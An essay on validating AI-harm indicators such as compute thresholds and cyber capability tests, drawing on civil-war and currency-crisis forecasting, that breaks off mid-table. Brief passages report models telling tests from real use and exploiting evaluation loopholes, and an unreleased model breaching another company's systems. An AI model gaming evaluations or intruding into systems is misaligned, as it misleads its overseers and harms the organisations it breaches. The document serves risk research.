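# Validating Leading Indicators of AI-Enabled Harm Before the Harm Occurs

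## What a leading indicator of AI-enabled harm claims

A leading indicator is a quantity measured now that people claim helps predict a later event. Doctors measure blood pressure, for example, because a high reading today helps them estimate the chance of a stroke in ten years. In AI governance, the later event is harm done with or by AI systems, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital or the release of a pathogen. AI governance relies mostly on two indicators. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The other is the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Laws and company policies already impose duties based on both.

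The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" that makes leading indicators attractive. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. A good leading indicator would ease this dilemma, but a bad one would make it worse because people would wrongly believe they had a warning system. It is hard to tell good indicators from bad ones when the harm is rare or has never happened. This has already been a problem in forecasting war, where models that explain past wars have often predicted new ones badly.

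### From training compute to harm

Training compute is several steps removed from harm. More compute makes AI systems more capable, which changes what people or AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) can do. Some of those people or agents then attempt something harmful, and some attempts succeed and cause damage. Anyone who uses a measurement at one step to predict harm has to justify every later step with argument or data.

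The link from compute to capability is fairly well documented. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability has so far risen with training compute, though recent algorithmic progress suggests that developers could build high-risk systems with less compute than previously believed. Bengio and colleagues add that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training run, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. More initial training still helps, but two models with the same initial compute can differ considerably in ability.

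What people can then do with the model depends on uplift, which is how much better they perform a task with AI than with the tools they already have. A model may recite a laboratory procedure perfectly and give no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. A low test score may also hide a dangerous ability, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

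Harm also requires someone to attempt it. When people misuse a model, the attempt depends on their motives and access, which a test of the model doesn't measure. With AI agents, an attempt can happen before the model is released. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, an unreleased model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

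The damage depends on the defenders as well as the attackers, and how much of it to attribute to AI depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected harm from the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts a baseline without AI. For cybercrime, it puts that baseline at roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $1 billion a year from AI would be too small to detect in the totals.

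### Where thresholds sit on the chain

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties apply. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers safeguards or restrictions. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm itself. The more directly a threshold measures harm, the harder it is to tell whether a model has crossed it. Developers can forecast training compute early in a project, but they need a trained model and a good test to measure capability. To estimate risk, they must also estimate how likely that capability is to lead to harm and how severe the harm would be.

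Other industries use risk thresholds. US aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can set such numbers because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Developers of frontier AI lack that history.

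Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from risk factors to harm. It then uses the model to work out the capabilities at which risk would exceed the acceptable level, and bases its decisions on those capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues use the term key risk indicator for the measurable proxies, such as benchmark scores, that set the values in a risk model. In this scheme, compute serves only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. The approach is sensible, but errors in the risk model carry over into the capability thresholds.

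### The current wording

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, following the consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent, and it must amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. The Act's definition, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The compute threshold is therefore a proxy for being near the frontier, and only the name "systemic risk" connects it to harm.

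California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable one) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. The full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers nearly the whole chain from compute to harm. Large frontier developers must publish how they define their own capability thresholds for "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The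 incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition also includes a counterfactual, since it excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

New York has enacted the same pair of tests, which take effect on 1 January 2027 under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law originally used compute to define a large developer as well, but the amendment substituted California's revenue figure. Revenue is not a link in the chain. Using it spares small companies the burden, which is a reasonable aim for a law, but it does not indicate danger.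 A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must assess recent evidence, and AGORA's copy of the law lists what it must take into account: thresholds in other laws and standards, the views of stakeholders, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify whether it does, and simplicity. The list does not include whether models above the threshold of 10^26 operations go on to cause more harm than models below it.

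AI companies set most capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a model at the Critical level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without a human directing each step. OpenAI believes Astra is its first model to meet this description. The wording may change, since the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

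Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold. In the September 2025 version of its framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model crosses the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic had no cyber threshold when they compared the three companies in July 2026. It had left the matter undecided in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0 (February 2026). Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but its policy doesn't commit it to any safeguard based on the results.

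OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes what would happen in the world compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI can use test results alone to decide whether a model has reached its threshold, but Google DeepMind also needs an estimate of harm.

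### Four claims that one indicator may carry

Someone who calls training compute or a test score an indicator of risk may mean that it selects cases worth examining, that it predicts harm, that the thing it measures causes harm, or that acting on it reduces harm. It is easy to slide from one of these to the next. Take the test that Anterola and colleagues use as their proxy for cyber ability, a simulated corporate network in which an attack has 32 steps, and imagine a rule that flags every model able to complete 20 of them. (The cut-off is invented, and so are the cases below.)

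Suppose experts examine a few dozen models at length and find that nearly every model with serious attack skills completes 20 steps, while few of the others do. A rule that flags models completing 20 steps is then a good filter for those skills. It would be a good filter even if AI added no harm, perhaps because companies restrict access to the skilled models and criminals manage with the tools they already have. Showing that the rule is a good filter therefore requires thorough examinations of models on both sides of the 20-step threshold, but no data on harm.

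Showing that an indicator predicts harm requires data on both. Suppose each year's best AI model score on a test of cyberattack ability tracks the next year's losses from cybercrime. An insurer could use that score to forecast losses. But it might be useless for choosing which models to examine, if the leading models in any one year all score about the same. Attack ability might also have no effect on the losses. As more business moves online, criminals find more to steal and developers find more money for training, so losses and scores could rise together without one causing the other. This growth would be a confounder, a factor that affects both the indicator and the harm. If it fully explained the correlation, holding down the scores would not reduce the losses.

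The causal claim is that changing attack ability alone would change the amount of harm. A factor for which this is true is a driver of harm. Ability may be a driver, but the score that measures it is not. A driver can still be a poor predictor. Suppose companies put their tightest safeguards on their highest-scoring models, so that a 30-step model does almost no damage while a 12-step model that anyone can download does a lot. Higher scores would then be associated with less harm across models, and a 20-step threshold would select the wrong model for examination. Further restrictions on that model would achieve nothing because it is already restricted. Ability would still be a driver, since making the downloadable model more capable would increase the damage. To show this, researchers need comparisons that hold access and safeguards fixed, ideally experiments that randomly assign who works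 with the more capable model.

Whether acting on the indicator reduces harm depends more on the rule than on the model. Even if ability does drive harm, a company that withdraws its flagged model may only send attackers to a competitor's. The rule might also work for reasons unrelated to the score. If a flag obliges a company to secure its servers and watch for abuse, harm may fall, but it would have fallen just as far if the model had been flagged at random. The rule's effect is the difference between harm with the rule and harm without it. Evidence of that effect has to come from comparing places or periods where the rule applied with others where it didn't, preferably for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

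### Terms for testing a prediction

Of the four claims, prediction is probably the one that can most easily seem proved when it isn't. The base rate is the share of all cases considered in which the harm occurs. If 2 of 200 released models later figure in a serious attack, the base rate is 1 percent, and a forecaster who always answers "no" will be right 99 percent of the time without any indicator. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the models to which a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of serious misuse, about one in ten should end up seriously misused. Calibration is slow to check for rare harms. Fifty releases will pass without a single case about 61 percent of the time if the true rate is 1 percent per model, and about 22 percent of the time if it is 3 percent, so 50 releases without a case do little to distinguish the two rates.

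Suppose an analyst has ten years of scores and losses and finds a formula that connects them. The formula's fit to past data is how closely it reproduces those ten years. A good fit is easy to get, because she can try losses one year later or two, drop an odd year, or count only ransomware, and with ten data points some combination will match by luck. An out-of-sample test applies the formula to cases she did not use to build it, such as other countries or years she set aside. This makes a lucky match much less likely but still possible, since she may have known roughly how the set-aside years turned out, or tried several formulas on them and kept the best one. In a prospective test, she fixes and records the prediction before anyone knows the outcome, which prevents both problems. But she then has to wait for the outcome, and for a harm that may never happen, the test can run for years without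 giving an answer.

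## Why models that fit past conflicts predict new ones poorly

Civil war researchers can already run tests that AI governance researchers mostly have to wait for. They have decades of records and enough wars for statistical analysis, and some of them published forecasts years ago that can now be checked. The data usually come as country-years, with one row for each country in each year, and researchers most want to predict onsets, the starts of new wars. A typical study looks for features of a country, such as its income or terrain, that correlate with onsets. Researchers have found many that pass the usual statistical tests, but these have helped surprisingly little in predicting the next war.

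### Significant variables, weak forecasts

Two models from the early 2000s shaped research on civil war. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler held that wars start where rebels have an economic opportunity, such as natural resources they can loot. James Fearon and David Laitin put more weight on conditions that give rebels an advantage over the state, including rough terrain, a large population and political instability. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, compared the statistical significance of each variable in two of the most influential civil-war models with its power to predict. They concluded that significance is a misleading guide to what matters for the onset of war. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, write that models based on Fearon and Laitin's theory made surprisingly poor forecasts, and that those based on Collier and Hoeffler's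 did little better.

A variable can be statistically significant and still be nearly useless for prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that wars begin in 1.5 percent of 5,000 country-years without oil exports and in 3 percent of 1,000 country-years with them. If oil made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance only about once in a thousand tries, so the result is significant by the usual standards. But a forecaster who predicts war in every oil-exporting country-year will be right 30 times and wrong 970 times, and will miss the other 75 wars. A significant result means that the two rates probably differ, but both may still be too low to act on.

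Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, then tested Fearon and Laitin's model on later years. They fitted it to the original data, which end in 1999, and computed each country's chance of a new war in each year from 2000 to 2009. A new war began in 40 of these 1,310 country-years. The number of those 40 that the model catches depends on the cut-off, the probability above which a forecast counts as a warning.

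| Cut-off | Onsets caught, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 1,270 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 245 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 495 |

Even the two successes at the 0.5 cut-off are less impressive than they look. Both were in Nigeria, which the model identified as a dangerous country, but the predicted dates came from compounding the same yearly risk. The model gave Nigeria roughly a 15 percent chance of war for 2000. Ward and colleagues assumed the same chance for every later year and compounded it, so a country's figure rises with each year of peace and resets when a war begins. Nigeria's figure had reached 54 percent when a war began in 2004, and it had climbed back to 54 percent when the next one began in 2009.

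The compounding also makes the model look a little worse than it is, because it treats the chance of a war at some point up to 2009 as the chance of one in 2009. As a result, the forecasts add up to about 81 onsets, when only 40 occurred. Repeating the model's total for 2000 (1.86 expected onsets) for ten years gives about 19, which is too low. The model's ranking of countries depends less on this choice, and the ranking was mediocre. Given one country-year with an onset and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the one with the onset about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

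Ward and colleagues stress that Fearon and Laitin wanted to explain conflict, not forecast it. But governments take advice based on explanatory models, and a recommendation about which countries need help is a forecast, even if its author doesn't call it one. A law that singles out AI models above some level of compute also rests on a forecast, that those models are more likely to cause harm.

### Overfitting

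A model overfits when it reproduces coincidences in the data along with any real pattern. The coincidences don't recur, so the model does worse on new cases than on the old ones. Overfitting is more likely when a researcher can try many formulas and has few events to try them on.

In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) surveyed 242 Liberian towns and villages to predict which would see serious violence such as riots, murders or trials by ordeal. They assembled 56 possible risk factors, from ethnic composition to trust in the courts, and trained their models on data from 2010, when 42 communities had such violence. Even if none of the 56 factors were related to violence, about three would pass a conventional 5 percent significance test by chance. There are also about 3.8 million ways to choose five factors from the 56, and some of those combinations will fit the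 42 violent communities very well by chance.

Blair and colleagues ran more than 30 million specifications, so they needed protection against this. They used cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats the process with a different part held back. They also used lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the use of many factors and so drops most of them. Their best lasso model kept 5 of the 56 factors.

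These methods help, but a researcher who keeps whichever model scores best on the held-back data can overfit those data too. In a draft of their 2013 article, Ward and colleagues call this "second-order over-fitting" and say it is especially likely with few cases, many variables and short time series. They prefer to test a model on data the researcher could not have had while building it. Blair and colleagues did this by making their forecasts for 2012 before they collected that year's data.

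### Rare onsets

The most successful model of the period came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues describe it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democracy and mass killings. New episodes began in only 1.9 percent of about 7,500 country-years, so they borrowed a design from medicine and matched each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year. The model forecasts instability two years ahead using four variables: regime type, infant mortality, whether four or more neighboring countries are in conflict, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. It correctly classified about 80 percent of the onsets and 82 percent of the stable cases.

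The matched sample makes these figures look better than they would in a forecast covering every country. With 117 onsets and 351 stable cases, the model gives about 94 correct alarms and 64 false ones. If it performed equally well on all 7,500 country-years, it would catch about 113 onsets and raise about 1,340 false alarms, or about twelve for every correct one. The true ratio might be lower, because the full set includes many rich democracies that are easy to classify. It might also be higher, because Goldstone and colleagues took their stable cases only from countries that stayed stable for at least four more years. This excluded countries sliding toward a crisis, which a forecaster could not identify in advance.

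Rare events also make it hard to tell which of two models is better. Blair and Sambanis proposed a model of civil-war onset based on theories of escalation and reported that it beat several alternatives, but their test data contained only 11 onsets. The model's ranking score was 85 percent, on the same measure where a coin flip gets 50. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found that the 95 percent interval for that score ran from 66 to 95 and that the lead over the alternatives was not statistically significant. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found that the claimed advantage depended on an unusual way of smoothing the curve used to calculate the score. When they fixed this and other mistakes, several of the ad hoc alternatives scored higher than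 the escalation model.

### High-risk places, unknown dates

Fearon and Laitin's model has eleven variables, including mountainous terrain, ethnic and religious diversity, oil exports, population and income. Terrain is fixed and most of the others change slowly, so a country with a high risk score this year will almost certainly have one next year, whether or not a war is coming. These variables can distinguish Nigeria's risk from Norway's, but they are unlikely to show how Nigeria's risk changed between 2003 and 2004.

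The Task Force model has a milder form of the same weakness. When a country enters the top tenth of estimated risk, its chance of instability is almost 50 percent within five years and nearly 70 percent within ten. Goldstone and colleagues reasonably describe this group as a powerful marker of impending instability, but the instability may be a decade away, and a government deciding when to send mediators would want a narrower window.

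van der Maat (2018) complains that this kind of research explains where civil wars happen and leaves their timing to noise or outside shocks. He finds the resulting view, that war will eventually come wherever it can, deeply unsatisfactory. The theory is hard to refute as well as hard to use, since a high-risk country that stays at peace may simply not have had its war yet.

Faster-moving data should help with timing. In the second half of their 2013 project, Ward and colleagues built a model that makes monthly predictions up to six months ahead. They report that its forecasts were about as accurate as its fit to the previous ten years, which suggests it wasn't badly overfitted. But if the model gets credit for predicting each month of an insurgency that began years ago, high accuracy doesn't show that it can predict when a new one will start.

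### Causes that change

A model that avoids overfitting can still fail because the world has changed since the data were collected. The factors that made countries unstable during the Cold War may matter less afterwards, and researchers cannot detect that change from the older data alone, however carefully they analyze it.

Goldstone and colleagues did test their model on later years. They asked how well an analyst would have done by estimating the model in 1994 and using it to rank countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, updating the weights as new data came in. The test covered 1,246 country-years and included every eligible country, which removes the problem with the matched sample. However, they had chosen the four variables and the regime categories while working with data up to 2003, so an analyst in 1994 could not have known to use them.

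Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer tested the same model over a longer period in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020). Its predictive power varied considerably over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies of a kind the model rated fairly safe, did not fully explain the decline. The researchers found similar problems in other forecasts, including one of armed conflict, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time.

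The model may have performed best in the test period because that decade happened to suit it, or because events in that decade influenced the choice of variables. If the second is true, the original test overstated the model's accuracy, but the poor performance since then is a problem either way.

Changes in measurement can look like changes in the world. In the Liberian surveys, the share of communities reporting serious violence fell from 37 percent in 2008 to 17 percent in 2010. Part of the drop came from a reworded question. The first survey asked about serious fights, and later ones asked about fights with weapons. When Blair and colleagues left out fights altogether, the share still fell from 29 to 16 percent, so most of the change was probably real. They could check this because they had designed the questionnaire. A similar check will be harder for anyone comparing ten years of incident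 reports from several organizations.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information it would not have when making a real prediction. The test then measures how well the model uses that information. In the 2010s, several political scientists reported that machine-learning methods predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. These methods included random forests, which average the output of many decision trees. Some of these researchers claimed nearly perfect accuracy.

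Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and narrowed them to the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors that caused leakage, and these were the only four that claimed superior performance for machine learning. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

Three of the errors involved missing values. Historical data on poor and war-torn countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates based on the rest of the dataset (imputation). One team imputed its training and test data together, so the filled-in numbers carried information from one into the other. Two later papers reused the imputed dataset incorrectly. The fourth paper included variables that were themselves proxies for civil war, the outcome it was trying to predict.

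Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the machine-learning models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead over it on the ranking score fell from 14 percentage points to 1. The errors were visible only in the code and data, not in the papers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the journal version of the study, adds that leakage affects logistic regression too, so choosing a simpler method does not rule it out. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers.

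In the Task Force model, the regimes at greatest risk are partial democracies with factionalism, meaning polarized, winner-take-all politics. Their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of full autocracies. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the people who coded factionalism had counted low-level violence as a sign of it, so the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of unrest to the model. The estimates for regime type barely changed, which is good evidence against Vreeland's objection. It is weaker evidence against hindsight bias, because a coder who knows that a country later became unstable may judge its earlier politics to have been more factional, and controlling for unrest would not remove that bias.

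### What forecasters get right

In 2011, forecasters at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published the probability of armed conflict in every country for every year to 2050, using poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and past conflict in the country and its neighbours. In *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021), they compared their forecasts for 2010 to 2018 with what happened. When a probability above 50 percent counted as a prediction of war, the model had predicted 30 percent of the wars, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 30 percent raised the share of wars predicted to nearly 70 percent and the false-alarm rate to 3.5 percent.

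These figures are much better than those for Fearon and Laitin's model, but the task was easier. They cover all wars, including those already under way when the forecast began. Most wars last longer than a year, so predicting that the countries at war now will be at war next year is fairly accurate and requires no theory. A fair test compares a conflict model with that rule. Most of the model's practical value lies in predicting when wars will start or stop, which the rule cannot do.

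The Oslo model got some of those right, including a conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. It also identified most of the small conflicts that later killed more than 1,000 people in a year. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria, and Nygård and colleagues say that it often predicts that a war will occur but not when. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), the academic version of the same check, reports that the model did worse on low-level conflict than on major conflict and missed some broader regional shifts. The team still calls the predictions "meaningful and reasonably accurate", which seems right for the location of conflicts but generous for their timing.

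The Liberian forecasts show how much a model's usefulness depends on the cut-off. The best model predicted up to 88 percent of the communities that had serious violence in 2012, with about 4.5 false alarms for each correct one. Since 40 of the 242 communities had violence, the model raised roughly 35 correct alarms and 158 false ones, flagging about 80 percent of all communities. Flagging 80 percent at random would have caught about 80 percent of the violent communities, so at this cut-off the model added very little.

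Its ranking was more useful. The model ranked a violent community above a peaceful one 65 percent of the time, which Blair and colleagues rightly compare with early models of whole countries. Police with enough officers for 20 villages would do somewhat better with this ranking than without one. County officials had also nominated the communities as unusually prone to disputes, which had already partly removed the easy distinction between quiet places and troubled ones.

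Competitions with secret or future outcomes deal with leakage more thoroughly, since nobody can tune a model to outcomes they can't see. VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project at PRIO and Uppsala University, ran one in 2023 and 2024. Entrants forecast the number of deaths in armed conflict and gave a spread of possible values to show their uncertainty. According to PRIO (2024), 13 teams had entered at least 23 models by 23 June 2024, all with forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. The organizers put the forecasts on a public dashboard and planned to evaluate them monthly as records of deaths came in. They also set simple benchmark models for the entries to beat, which guards against crediting a complicated model for predicting only that current wars will continue. The contest can't do much about changes in the causes of conflict, because the model that wins over one twelve-month period may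 just have suited that period.

### Which of these problems AI indicators share

Rarity also makes AI indicators hard to validate, and the problem is much worse for catastrophic harm. Conflict researchers have trouble modeling instability from 141 episodes, and there is no comparable record for modeling the catastrophic incidents that California's law covers.

Overfitting is mainly a danger for common harms such as fraud and computer intrusions, because they leave enough records for an analyst to search for an indicator that matches them. Legislators did not derive the legal compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations by searching records of harm, so they could not have overfitted the thresholds to those records. But this also means that the thresholds lack even the support of a good fit to past harms.

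Probably the most serious problem shared by forecasts of conflict and of AI-enabled harm is that the causes change over time. The Task Force model lost accuracy over a decade or so. Any link between initial training compute and danger could weaken within a few years as algorithms and post-training techniques improve. Capability scores are less vulnerable, because a good test detects an ability however the developer produced it. But the link between ability and harm can also shift when defenders patch their systems or a company loosens its safeguards.

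The problem of slow variables applies only partly to AI. The compute used to train a model is as fixed after training as a country's mountains, and it stays the same even if criminals find a way to remove the model's safeguards two years later. Compute might therefore help to decide which models to watch, but not when to expect trouble. Across successive generations of models, the problem is almost the reverse, because compute and test scores have risen so quickly that they will correlate with anything else that has risen. Goldstone and colleagues avoided such trends by comparing countries within the same year, but the leading AI models of any one year may be too similar for that comparison to show much.

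Leakage is a risk for any model fitted to past AI incidents. Suppose an analyst collects 200 released AI systems and sets half aside for testing. Many will be modified versions of the same few base models, so the training data will include systems closely related to the test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same mistake in a study of tissue samples, where observations of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. They also describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. An analyst could easily repeat this second mistake by predicting misuse from a company's restrictions on a model, when the company had imposed them because of misuse.

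Forecasts of AI-enabled harm are subject to a form of leakage that conflict researchers don't face. If the questions from a capability test appear in an AI model's training data, the model's score may be too high even before a forecaster uses it.

Conflict forecasters can also use the fact that a war this year is a strong sign of war next year. Forecasters of ransomware losses can likewise start from last year's losses. The worst AI harms lack this kind of record. For a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out, last year's figure is zero, so this method will forecast zero every year, including the year the attack happens.

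## Stating the claim and testing it on later events

Researchers could check the conflict forecasts because someone had recorded which countries were at risk and over which years. Claims about AI indicators are rarely that specific. In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (a safety report that accompanies a model) that models would cross its High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". In February 2026, the company began treating a model as High. The prediction had no deadline, so it could never have failed, even though it appears to have come true. It was also about how OpenAI would classify its models, not about harm.

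### Writing down the claim

To make a claim testable, a forecaster has to specify the indicator and how to measure it, the models the claim covers, the harm and who will judge whether it occurred, the time horizon, the indicator level that triggers an alarm, a rival forecast to beat, and the result that would count as failure. To make the test prospective, she should date and publish all of this in advance. If she leaves a detail open, she can later settle it in her own favor, perhaps without noticing.

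OpenAI's cyber tests are a good example because the company has published a lot about them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string. CVE-Bench tests whether it can consistently find and exploit flaws in web applications. Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out a whole operation in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet OpenAI's thresholds on all three, so OpenAI treated it as having High cyber capability. The company called this a precaution because it considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

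Small details of measurement can decide whether such an indicator raises an alarm. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it did not operate consistently enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, that model scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If OpenAI classified the two models differently because of CVE-Bench, running it again might have reversed the result.

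The claim should cover weaker models as well as OpenAI's newest ones. Nearly all of the newest models will probably be flagged from now on, so a claim limited to them would leave almost no unflagged models for comparison. The claim should also state whether unreleased models count.

Defining the harm is harder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can test an indicator against events that rare within a few years. A forecaster can choose a smaller harm of the same kind, but then she has to assume that what predicts small intrusions also predicts enormous ones. She also has to name the record she will use to measure the harm. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of their $500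 billion baseline. The larger figure draws on victim surveys and includes spending on defense, so the two could easily move in different directions from year to year.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, almost any bad event can look like the one the indicator was supposed to predict.

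A completed form for OpenAI's three tests might look like this. The tests and thresholds are OpenAI's, and the other entries are invented.

| Entry | Cyber example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Results on OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, CVE-Bench and Cyber Range, with the test versions and number of attempts frozen on 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Every model that OpenAI tests in 2027 and 2028, released or not, including other developers' models that anyone can download |
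| Harm | An unauthorized intrusion into another organization's working systems, in which the model carries out most of the steps and the victim loses at least $1 million |
| Judge | Three outside investigators who do not see the test results |
| Time horizon | 12 months from the model's first test |
| Alarm level | The model meets all three thresholds, which the forecaster takes to mean a 10 percent chance of the harm |
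| Rival forecast | A 2 percent chance for every model, whatever its results |
| Failure | No such intrusion among the first 30 flagged models, or a rival forecast that does at least as well |

If each flagged model has a 10 percent chance of causing such an intrusion within 12 months, there is only about a 4 percent chance that 30 of them will cause none. Seeing no intrusions would therefore be a good reason to reject the claim. At the rival's 2 percent, the chance of seeing none is about 55 percent. These figures treat the models as independent, which overstates the strength of the test, because successive models from one company share many of the same flaws and safeguards. Safeguards added after an alarm may also prevent the harm, which would make a good indicator appear inaccurate.

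### Moving forward one year at a time

A forecaster who registers this claim in January 2027 will wait until the end of 2029 for the last results. In the meantime, she can test her formula on past years. She fits it to data up to some year, predicts the next year, and records the error. Then she adds that year to the data and repeats. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't keep the years in order, so it may use 2025 events to predict 2023 events.

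She then compares her errors with those of simpler methods. Suppose serious intrusions number 40, 50, 65, 75, 95 and 110 in six successive years, and she forecasts the last three. Repeating the previous year's count gives an average error of 15. Adding the average yearly rise so far to that count gives an average error of about 4. If her formula uses AI test scores and has an average error of 8, it easily beats the first method but does worse than the second, so the scores haven't improved on what she could have forecast from past counts alone.

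It is important to compare AI indicators with a simple time trend because scores can rise very quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

A replay is fair only if it uses the data as they stood at the time. This is difficult with test scores because developers keep changing the tests. OpenAI reworked its capture-the-flag set in July 2025 and added Cyber Range scenarios in August, November and the following February. An analyst who reruns old models on the newest version gets scores that no forecaster had when those models came out. Outcomes also become known late. With a 12-month horizon, an alarm raised by a model in February 2026 cannot be counted as false until February 2027. A replay that counts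 it as false any earlier has leakage, meaning it uses information that was not yet available.

Even in a careful replay, the forecaster chooses her indicators knowing roughly what happened. The Political Instability Task Force's test on 1995–2004 had the same weakness, and economists encountered it in the late 1990s.

### Currency crises in 1997

A currency crisis is a sudden collapse in a currency's value or a rapid loss of the reserves that support it. By 1996 economists had published several models that seemed to explain past crises well. In 1997, crises hit Thailand, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well three of those models, used in late 1996, would have predicted these crises. They re-estimated each model on earlier data, ranked countries by predicted risk, and compared the ranking with how severely each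 country was hit in 1997.

| Model | Share of variation in the 1997 ranking explained | Significantly better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart | 28% | Yes |
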